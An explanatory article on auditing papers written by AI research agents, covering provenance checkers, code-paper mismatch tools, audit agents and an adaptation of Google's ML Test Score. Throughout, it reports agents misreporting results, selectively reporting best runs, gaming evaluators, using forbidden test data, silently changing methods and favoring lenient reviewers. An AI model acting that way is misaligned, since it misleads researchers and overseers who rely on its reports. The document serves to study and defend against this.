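Few of these failures concerned outright cheating, such as inventing data. Criteria on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and those on whether numbers traced back to recorded results failed 38%. Criteria on hard-coded values, which would expose results typed directly into a program, failed only 1%. Typically, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

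The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for the result the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source: the files give this value, but for something else | 47 |
| Not found: no file supports the value | 6 |

Of the 211 numbers in the sample, 53 were unsupported, and 47 of those were real values from a different experiment, metric or run. That is 89% of the unsupported numbers, or 81% after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample. They deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so 53 in 211 is not an estimate of how often agents' numbers are wrong.

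Some of these mix-ups would be hard to spot in a finished paper. One agent credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run. Others reported a standard deviation as an average error, or a single seed's result as the average of three. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but in its files that number was the time a step had taken, in seconds.

The six missing numbers do not prove fabrication either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

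### Why a search of the files accepts almost everything

The obvious check, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the study's two samples. A number with the wrong source always passes because, by definition, it is somewhere in the files.

Many other wrong numbers pass because they happen to match an unrelated number in the logs. Only about 1,000 percentages have one decimal place, so if an agent's logs contain 5,000 percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100, any given value has a better than 99% chance of appearing. When the researchers searched real files for numbers they had deliberately made wrong, 88% matched a number in the files.

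### How the provenance checker works

The study's own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that describe the matching value in the files. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model. For each paper, it takes these steps:

1. Extract every number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits, along with its context. In a table, the context is the row label, column header and caption.
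2. Collect all values from files that programs wrote, such as logs and result tables, with the names and file paths that describe them. Leave out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes.
3. Find every value that rounds to the reported number.
4. Score how well the description of each match fits the context in the paper.
5. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are slightly wrong versions of the number. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
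6. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words that describe a matching value, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where the vertical bars stand for the number of words in a set. Shared words raise the score, and a long, generic description lowers it.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry called `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The checker left that number unresolved, and human annotators had labeled it as having the wrong source.

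The annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers to be traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The checker certifies only about 23% of reported results, but the annotators could trace most of the others too, an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. An uncertified number therefore needs further checking, but the lack of certification is not evidence of an error.

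Given the same evidence as the annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognized more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones, 19 of 53 compared with the checker's seven. Among numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from just four papers.

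### Tracing the 86.0% in the review example

In the review example, the agent's paper has a table with a row labeled "Filtered", a column labeled "Test accuracy" and the value 86.0%. The results file of the filtered run, `filtered.json`, might contain these two entries:

| Entry | Value | Reviews right |
|---|---|---|
| `val_accuracy` | 0.860 | 1,720 of 2,000 |
| `test_accuracy` | 0.846 | 1,692 of 2,000 |

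The 86.0% is the validation score. Both sets contain 2,000 reviews, so the count of 1,720 does not reveal the mistake. If the baseline's 84.0% is a test score, the gain shrinks from two points to 0.6, or 12 reviews, which is less than half the 1.27-point standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. A validation score also tends to be too high, because the agent used the same reviews to choose its settings.

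The provenance checker could miss this. The context in the paper is {filtered, test, accuracy}, and the description of the matching value is {filtered, val, accuracy}. They share two words out of four different ones, so

s = 2 / (√4 × √3) ≈ 0.58,

far above the limit of 0.12. The decoys run from 85.0% to 87.0% in steps of 0.2 points. If the files hold only final scores, none of the decoys matches anything, and the checker certifies the wrong number.

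The reviewer can avoid this by first finding the entry for the filtered run's test accuracy, then comparing its value with the one in the paper. Here that takes one lookup because the entries have clear names.

If the names are unclear, the reviewer can use a perturbation test, which changes one part of the input and repeats the calculation to see whether that part matters. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends this test for checking AI-produced results. The reviewer could change the labels of 200 test reviews that the classifier got right and rerun the evaluation. The reported 86.0% would fall by ten points if it is the test accuracy and stay exactly the same if it is a validation score.

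### Papers that do not match their code

A number in a paper can come from the right run even though that run used a different method from the one the paper describes. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They excluded 92 projects, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

The tool ReAgent lists a paper's claims, each with its dataset, settings and reported result, and looks for the code behind each one. It then runs the experiments and compares the results with those in the paper. It is allowed to correct a file path but not to change the method.

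To measure ReAgent's accuracy, the researchers also audited the remaining 96 projects themselves. They found at least one problem in 28 projects, and some had several:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code does something substantially different from the described method | 10 |
| Test data or labels leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| Settings differ from those in the paper | 4 |
| Part of the method is missing from the code | 4 |
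| A module exists but never really runs | 1 |
| The program contains typed-in results | 1 |
| Other problems, such as missing dependencies | 6 |

Running the code does not reveal most of these problems. The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 projects, but in eight of them the paper did not match the code. One project credited a drop in error to a particular kind of added feature, although its evaluation code used another technique. ReAgent caught seven of the eight mismatches by reading the code.

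ReAgent also raises many false alarms. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 39 projects for mismatches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 5 of the 28 projects that had one. A flag is therefore a reason to check the project further. All the projects came from one system, so the mismatch rate of 28 in 96 may not apply to other agents.

### Selected results and unsupported conclusions

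An accurate number from the right code can still mislead if the agent chose it from many. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification task that neither could have seen before. The results were mixed. Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no deliberate misuse of metrics, although a later summary says they found all four problems they tested for, from favorable benchmarks to selective reporting.

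Both systems choose which experiments to report using an internal reward that has access to test scores. The reward clearly favored experiments with high test scores, even when their training or validation results were weak. Both systems also sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that newer agents reported their results selectively. Epoch AI asked the agents to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, and the agents' write-ups overstated the results. According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. The task did not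 allow this selection, and little of the claimed improvement remained without it.

Agents can also draw conclusions that their evidence does not support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and a $3,000 model budget for each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

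The agent did all the engineering without help, but it rejected promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model and different software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

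### Audit agents with access to the full record

Many of these errors are invisible in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues built an automatic auditor that classified cases correctly 51% of the time from the paper alone, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how much a well-organized record helps audit agents detect exaggerated claims. Their research system saves every query, result and version of the code, and separate audit agents can search that history. The researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's reports and altered 25 to exaggerate the results. An audit agent running GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the full record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

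Auditors did worse on the records of two other research systems, partly because the evidence was scattered. In one case, a report no longer contained a warning that the agent had used the validation set both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change. This is close to the mistake in the review example.

In a second experiment, two groups of four people had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper:

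| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |

The abstract describes this as 14 times as many valid errors. That ratio depends on a single correct finding in the first group, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The second group had both the record and the agent, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

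The best evidence comes from an error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had instructions not to download test data for a protein benchmark, but an audit agent traced some of its stored predictions to such a download. The researchers went back to the last state saved before the download, blocked the relevant addresses and repeated the work done after that point.

### A project that checked its agents' work as it went

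An audit finds errors after the fact, but a team can also set conditions that each result must meet before it enters the paper. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders*, did this in a study of a small model that plays the game Doom by imitating a scripted player. Claude and GPT agents helped design the experiments, wrote the scripts, ran them and drafted the analyses. The team used four safeguards:

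- **Hashed preregistration.** Before each experiment, the team wrote down its plan and numerical criteria for success and computed a hash of the text, so that a reader with the original hash could detect any later edit.
- **Control runs.** Each analysis script first had to handle positive and negative controls. A positive control contains an effect that the script should find, and a negative control contains none.
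- **Scripted numbers.** A script produced every number in the paper from the logged game files, and an automatic gate checked the paper against those files.
- **Human review.** The authors reviewed every design and result.

The team had preregistered that a "strong success" required a remaining gap of no more than two points. Retraining improved the model, but the gap was still larger than that, so the paper reports a partial success.

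The team credits the safeguards with catching two errors. The first was in a statistic on how often the model agreed with the scripted player, which included decisions made after the ammunition ran out, when it no longer matters whether the model fires. The second was that an agent had shortened the manuscript while drafting without saying so. Neither error would have caused a crash or an unusual loss value. The number of errors the safeguards missed is unknown.

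Using a script to fill in the numbers would prevent many of the mix-ups in *Beyond fabrication*, but a script can also read the wrong entry. In the review example, a script that fills the test column from `val_accuracy` would print 86.0% every time, and a gate that reads the same entry would pass it.

### Which errors the product checks could catch

Checks on data, code and models could catch some of the errors in these audits. The others lie in what the agent selected, wrote or concluded:

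| Error | Could a data, code or model check catch it? | What else a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | Often, for example with a duplicate check on the combined sets | The record of downloads, for leaks from outside |
| A module that never runs | Yes, with a unit test that counts its calls | |
| Typed-in results | Yes, by changing the test labels and rerunning | |
| Settings that differ from the paper | No, because the code runs correctly | The saved settings next to the paper |
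| A missing or different method | No, for the same reason | The code next to the paper |
| A number from the wrong result | No, because the value itself is real | The entry for the result the paper names |
| The best of many runs | No, because each run may be sound | A log of every run, including the discarded ones |
| A conclusion that the evidence does not support | No | Someone who knows the research question |

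By this division, only nine of the 27 mismatches that Shen and colleagues sorted into named types could be found without reading the paper: the seven leaks, the unused module and the typed-in results.

An agent can also switch methods partway through an experiment and write correct code for the new one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated world. When training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler standard method. Unit tests for the new script could all pass even though the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The paper reports four attempts, all with models from 2025, and this was one of the three that failed.

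### Auditors with the same blind spots

When an agent writes its own checks, a misunderstanding can end up in both the work and the test, as when the agent in the review example takes its expected label shares from faulty data. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes another case from a fully autonomous run, in which several agents and a fixed program were supposed to check one another.

One agent chose the problem of sorting 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, using a sequence of comparisons fixed in advance, and wrote the scoring rule. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent entered the score range backwards, so a poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and a record-breaking one with 179 would have scored 0.364. The fixed checking program tested whether the scorer returned the right values for known cases, but not whether better solutions got higher scores. An auditing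 agent read the range as its author had intended and missed the error. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the record had two conflicting scores, but did not identify the cause.

No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did not change the outcome. If one had, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task. A simple test would have caught both mistakes by giving the scorer two solutions of known quality and checking that the better one scored higher.

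Agreement between auditors is weak evidence if they share an assumption. Eigner and colleagues point out that two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. They recommend finalizing the list of claims before running any checks, and writing each check from the original claim instead of translating it from another check. The auditor should see the claims, the source and the final files, but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them.

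Using a different model as the auditor helps only partly. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the papers in *Beyond fabrication*, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. The gap was largest for agents from Anthropic, which also makes Claude, though this could be chance. GPT-6 Astra also graded papers by an agent running GPT-6 Astra, and that agent's papers passed more often than any other agent's. Favoritism probably doesn't fully explain this, because the provenance checker, which uses no language model, also certified the largest share of that agent's numbers.

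Even a good auditor has no effect if the agent can choose which auditor to believe. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. According to the trade publication R&D World, the agent gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool and cited it in its final reports.

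Research systems themselves still rarely include outside checks. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that test their own results and use them to decide what to do next. Only one had a check with outside validation, and it predates language model agents.

An independent check of a single number can be very small. In the review example, the reviewer needs the filtered classifier's saved predictions for the test reviews and the original label file, but none of the agent's code. A few lines of code that match predictions to labels by review number and count the agreements would give 1,692, not 1,720.

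## The 28 tests applied to one agent-run experiment

Recounting the correct predictions settles only one number in the agent's paper, so a reviewer needs a longer list of checks to judge the whole experiment. Google's ML Test Score is a natural starting point because engineers have tried it on dozens of real systems. No version for research appears to have been published, so the adaptation below is an unsourced proposal, and other people might sort some of the tests differently.

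Of the 28 tests, twelve apply to the review example as they stand, nine need a new meaning, and seven have no counterpart. The last column scores a hypothetical, fairly careful agent by Google's rule, which gives one point for an automated test and half a point for a manual one.

| Test | Meaning | In the review example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data 1: schema | Same | The schema lists the three labels and the expected share of each. | 1 |
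| Data 2: every feature helps | New | Every part of the method helps. The filter should beat removing the same number of reviews at random. | 0 |
| Data 3: no feature costs too much | None | Nobody has to maintain the features after the experiment. | – |
| Data 4: features obey the rules | New | The agent uses only permitted data, and never the test labels. | 0.5 |
| Data 5: privacy | Same | No customer names appear in the saved files or the paper. | 1 |
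| Data 6: features are quick to add | None | A slow team can still get the right answer. | – |
| Data 7: feature code has tests | Same | Unit tests cover the loading code and the filter, including an empty review. | 1 |
| Model 1: reviewed and stored code | Same | Someone other than the author reads the code, and a repository keeps the version behind each run. | 1 |
| Model 2: offline scores track the effect on users | New | The benchmark score tracks what the paper claims. | 0 |
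| Model 3: tuned hyperparameters | Same | The baseline gets as many trials as the filtered classifier. | 0 |
| Model 4: effect of age | None | Nobody plans to use the classifier next year. | – |
| Model 5: a simpler model is not better | Same | A program that counts favorable and unfavorable words does worse than both classifiers. | 1 |
| Model 6: slices | Same | Accuracy holds up in each class and on long reviews. | 1 |
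| Model 7: inclusion | New | The paper states whose reviews the claim covers. A filter that drops misspelled reviews may drop many by people writing in a second language. | 0.5 |
| Infrastructure 1: reproducible training | Same | Two runs with one seed give identical weights on the same machine. | 1 |
| Infrastructure 2: unit tests of model code | Same | The classifier completes a training step and can memorize 30 reviews. | 1 |
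| Infrastructure 3: whole pipeline | Same | One command leads from the raw files to the accuracy table, first on 200 reviews. | 1 |
| Infrastructure 4: quality check before serving | New | A result has to pass a check before it enters the paper. | 0 |
| Infrastructure 5: following one example | Same | A reviewer can follow one review from the raw file to its predicted class. | 0.5 |
| Infrastructure 6: canary | None | There are no users for a trial release. | – |
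| Infrastructure 7: rollback | None | There is no live model to replace. | – |
| Monitoring 1: changes in other systems | New | The agent records library versions and hashes of the dataset, and stops if one differs. | 1 |
| Monitoring 2: inputs match the schema | New | All three sets match it in both runs, and both runs use the same test set. | 1 |
| Monitoring 3: same feature values | New | Training and evaluation turn a review into the same numbers. | 0 |
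| Monitoring 4: models are not too old | None | The experiment ends before the model can age. | – |
| Monitoring 5: no invalid numbers | Same | Training stops if the loss becomes infinite or undefined. | 1 |
| Monitoring 6: speed and memory | None | A slower run can be just as correct. | – |
| Monitoring 7: predictions on live data | New | The gain holds on reviews that people label after the agent has finished. | 0 |

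The rollback test was a borderline case. Queen and colleagues returned to an earlier saved state after an agent had downloaded test data, which is effectively a rollback. That repaired the project, but being able to undo work doesn't provide evidence about a finished result. Running time can also hint at an error. A filter that removes 3,000 of the 16,000 training reviews should shorten each pass through the data by about 19%, so an unchanged time would suggest that the filter removes nothing. Counting the reviews is a more direct check.

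Some researchers would object that the list is too long for research code. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) define levels that lead from a first idea to a finished product. At the level where experiments begin, Lavin and colleagues accept messy code and discourage full test coverage so that researchers can move fast. The next level requires documented, reproducible analyses that support the earlier claims. By that standard, the agent doesn't have to test the ideas it discards, but it must test the code behind any gain it reports.

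### The same review in training and evaluation

The agent's experiment has no serving code for Google's skew test to check, but it may well prepare text in both a training script and an evaluation script written later. Suppose the training script keeps the first 128 words of each review and the evaluation script keeps the last 128. Both scripts run, but accuracy on long reviews falls because of this mismatch, not because of the filter.

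To test for this, the reviewer sends the same 200 reviews through both scripts and compares the numbers that the classifier would receive, which must match exactly. The reviewer then loads the same saved weights into both scripts, switches off dropout and compares the predicted probabilities, allowing only for rounding. Breck and colleagues recommend counting the features that differ and the examples affected. In this case only reviews of more than 128 words would differ, which makes the cause easy to find.

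The test matters even more for language models, because the evaluation program also writes the prompt and extracts the answer from the reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured one model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. With the weights and questions fixed, three compatible setups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it scored the answer letters only at the first position of the reply but used a chat format that did not reliably put the answer there. In another experiment, one saved set of answers scored from 54.6% to 90.4%, depending on which of three rules extracted the final answer.

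This kind of mismatch can look like a difference in ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extraction program that took the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its answer, creating a 48-point gap between that model and comparable ones. An agent that fine-tunes a model and happens to teach it the expected format could report a similar gap as a gain in knowledge.

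Reinforcement learning allows a finer comparison. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the generating and training programs assign to each token, and reports that sometimes even the most likely token differs between the two. The comparison matches probabilities by position in the text, just as Google's key-join matches records by identifier.

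All of these comparisons find only differences. If both of the agent's scripts call the same faulty loading code, every number will match.

### From the benchmark to the claim

The agent claims that filtering helps a classifier sort customer reviews, but it has no product with users. Its evidence is 2,000 reviews from one source.

The reviewer can use Google's method of testing with a deliberately worse model. For example, the agent could train the baseline on only a quarter of the reviews, then score it on the usual test set and on 2,000 labeled reviews of other products. If accuracy falls by about five points on both, the test set is a reasonable guide to other reviews. If it falls by five points on the test set but hardly at all on the other products, a two-point gain on the test set is weak evidence about customer reviews in general, and the paper should limit its claim to reviews from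 the same source as the test set.

A benchmark can also measure something other than its stated subject. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* examined SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark that instructs models to select the correct answers, although the wording of some questions suggests that only one is correct. A model that picks one correct option when several are correct gets no credit, so its score depends partly on how it handles contradictory instructions.

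### Validation before reporting

A production pipeline can block a model whose quality is too low, and an agent's software can block a result in the same way. In *OmniScientist*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) built a research system whose agents cannot finish a stage until their output passes a set of fixed rules. For instance, the experiment stage requires at least one program that actually ran, at least four analyses and a count of all the statistical tests. If the output fails a rule, the agent receives the reason and keeps working.

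Across 36 projects, the rules blocked 115 attempts to finish, and all but four projects were sent back at least once. In 26 projects, the agent had left a non-significant analysis in the paper as a finding. The check that every reported number appears in a program's output failed only once, but it would accept numbers from the wrong experiment.

The system's remedy for non-significant analyses is questionable because it removes them from the paper and keeps them only in the project's records. The paper's correction for multiple tests must still count them, which limits the statistical harm. But if the agent in the review example tried ten filters and one seemed to work, a reader would want to see the other nine results.

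*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to review the agent's work as it accumulates. When the agent tries to finish, the session stays open until the reviewing model has checked the remaining steps. In 60 pairs of runs, the final number of integrity violations averaged 9.4 with the reviewer and 14.9 without it. The reviewing model also helped count the violations afterwards, so the agents may partly have learned to satisfy that model.

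### Rules and files outside the code

An instruction alone is not enough to enforce the rule against using test labels. Siow and colleagues left test files where agents could read them and told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. On tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of machine learning competitions, agents exploited test cases or gamed the evaluator in 88% of runs. In the review example, it would be safer to keep the 2,000 test labels on a machine the agent cannot access.

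Agents can also use the wrong files by mistake. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task in which a collaborator's script downloads an outdated dataset whose hash does not match, and the agent is supposed to notice and stop. In the projects run by Trehan and Chopra, an agent told to look up the newest version of a library skipped the search and installed an old one. People are often careless about this too. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) found that only 39.2% of the repositories from a major 2024 conference had the two files that usually list a project's required libraries, although a single command can create either file.

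### The score, and whether the minimum still makes sense

The experiment scores 0 under Google's original rule, which uses the lowest group total, because it has no live system to monitor. The rubric describes a score of 0 as a research project, which is accurate here but doesn't separate careful research from careless. The score also depends on the scorer's judgment. Breck and colleagues apply the test for invalid numbers during training, so a generous scorer could count it and raise the total to 1.

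Without the seven tests that have no counterpart, the result looks very different:

| Group | Tests left | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 3.5 |
| Model | 6 | 3.5 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3.0 |

The final score is 3.0, which counts as "reasonably tested" on Google's scale. Yet the agent ran each method only once, and its baseline is three points below the published figure. The schema earned a full point, and would earn it even if the agent inferred it from wrongly loaded labels. The top band, above 5, can't be reached because three of the groups now have only five tests each.

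Using the lowest group total as the score makes sense for a product, and Lavin and colleagues similarly rate a system at the level of its least ready part. But the monitoring group in the translated list mixes library versions, evaluation code and new reviews, so its total has little meaning. A single fault, such as copied test reviews, can also overturn a claim no matter how many points its group has.

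Research is better suited to conditions that a result must meet. The benchmark behind *Beyond fabrication* has three gates in sequence, for integrity, completeness and scientific quality. A paper must meet every criterion in a gate to pass it, and none of the 135 papers passed all three.

Making all 21 tests compulsory would go too far. If each wrongly fails a sound experiment 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 35% of sound experiments would fail at least one. With five compulsory conditions, the share is about 10%. For the review example, these five would be sensible:

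- The training set contains no test reviews.
- The reported accuracy matches a recount from the saved predictions.
- The code does what the paper describes.
- The baseline reaches its published score within the agreed tolerance.
- The gain is clear over five runs of each method.

The agent's experiment fails the last two tests, and no one has to look for bugs to see this. The other tests can stay on a list, each marked passed, failed or not run, with no total.

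### What the rubric lacks

Google's 28 tests leave out repeated runs, a reproduced baseline and the provenance of each number. Checklists written for research cover some of this. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* requires a paper to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs, an average and a measure of variation. *REFORMS* (2024) offers a reporting template for any science that uses machine learning. Both set standards for what a paper discloses, so a paper can meet them and still report a false result.

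Wolter and Veeramacheneni propose a short list of questions for reviewers, such as whether the code has automatic tests and fixed seeds. They accept that "no" is sometimes a reasonable answer, and warn that pushing too hard for tests could lead authors to withhold their code.

Ding and colleagues proposed a checklist specifically for research agents. It requires the source and tuning budget of each baseline, a dated record of the hypotheses, and an evaluator separate from the system that made the claim. They did not measure how many systems meet these three requirements. In their survey of 24 systems, 67% disclosed how they selected results, though two coders agreed on only 60% of a sample of these judgments.

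Repetition should sometimes include the agent's own decisions. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had agents analyze 11 datasets repeatedly. A single analysis could produce a positive finding for each dataset, but six datasets failed at least one of two checks: whether the repeated analyses clearly supported a finding, and whether they differed from analyses of noise. A reviewer could adapt the noise check by secretly replacing the agent's filter with random removal and counting how often the agent still reports a gain.

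The experiment also must not continue until the baseline has been reproduced, since agents may not stop by themselves. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below established results.

### Which check to run first, and who should run it

Suppose the checks are independent and the reviewer stops at the first serious fault. If a check takes time c and has a probability p of finding such a fault, the expected total time is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of

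c / p.

A duplicate check might take five minutes and have a 5% chance of finding a fault, which averages 100 minutes per fault found. Ten training runs might take 300 minutes and have a 40% chance of overturning the claim, which averages 750 minutes per claim overturned. The duplicate check should therefore come first, although it is much less likely to find anything. Also, if the reviewer finds copied reviews after the ten runs, the agent has to repeat all ten.

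| Check, in order | Typical cost | What it can rule out | Who sets the expected result | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount from saved predictions | Minutes | An accuracy from the wrong set or run | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Schema, duplicates, identical test sets | Minutes | Wrong label shares, exact copies, a changed test set | Reviewer, before loading | A program, on every run |
| One training step, 30 memorized reviews, optimizer's list of weights | Minutes | Common bugs in training code | Agent | A program, on every run |
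| 200 reviews through both scripts | Minutes | Different text preparation in training and evaluation | Agent | A program, on every run |
| Code and settings against the paper | Hours | A method other than the one described | Reviewer, from the paper | A second model, then a person |
| Slices and new behavioral tests | Hours | Large losses that the average hides | Reviewer, after the agent has finished | Reviewer |
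| Tuned baseline, then five runs of each method | Hours to days of computing | A weak baseline, most lucky results | Reviewer, before the runs | Agent, with full logs |
| Newly labeled reviews | Days of labeling | A gain limited to the old test set | People who cannot see the predictions | Reviewer |

An automatic code scan can go near the top. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) has a small language model answer 66 fixed questions about a file, such as whether the code computes averages from test data before training. A scan takes one to two and a half minutes. On notebooks labeled by people, it found every case of this preprocessing leak, and 65% of its warnings were right. On code from published papers not used in its development, a larger model judged 54% of the warnings correct. The scan did not detect overlap between training and test sets, so it cannot replace the duplicate check.

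The checks that take the most resources are the easiest to skip. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) instructs its auditors to sanity-check every task but to fully rerun one only if a number is suspicious, inspection cannot resolve the doubt, and the rerun takes few resources. This rule is sensible for an audit of 100 tasks, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a paper's central claim, because a two-point gain that is due to luck doesn't look suspicious.

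The agent can write tests whose correct outcome depends on neither the data nor the claim. For example, a working classifier can memorize 30 reviews regardless of the experiment's result. But the expected share of neutral reviews, the tolerance for the baseline and how large a gain must be to be convincing could each decide the result, so someone other than the agent should set them before seeing the result.

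A second model can do much of the reading. In the version of RIDAR that audits finished runs, one model proposes violations, a model from another company accepts or rejects them, and a fixed program makes sure that the first model has covered every part of the record. On 60 runs that 17 researchers had annotated, 87% of the reported violations matched the annotations, and the system found 83% of the violations the researchers had marked. Because it missed the other 17%, a person has good reason to check the five compulsory conditions directly.

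That person should work from raw logs and saved predictions. Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent missed obvious failures because it relied on report files that were written while the experiments ran and already described them as successful.
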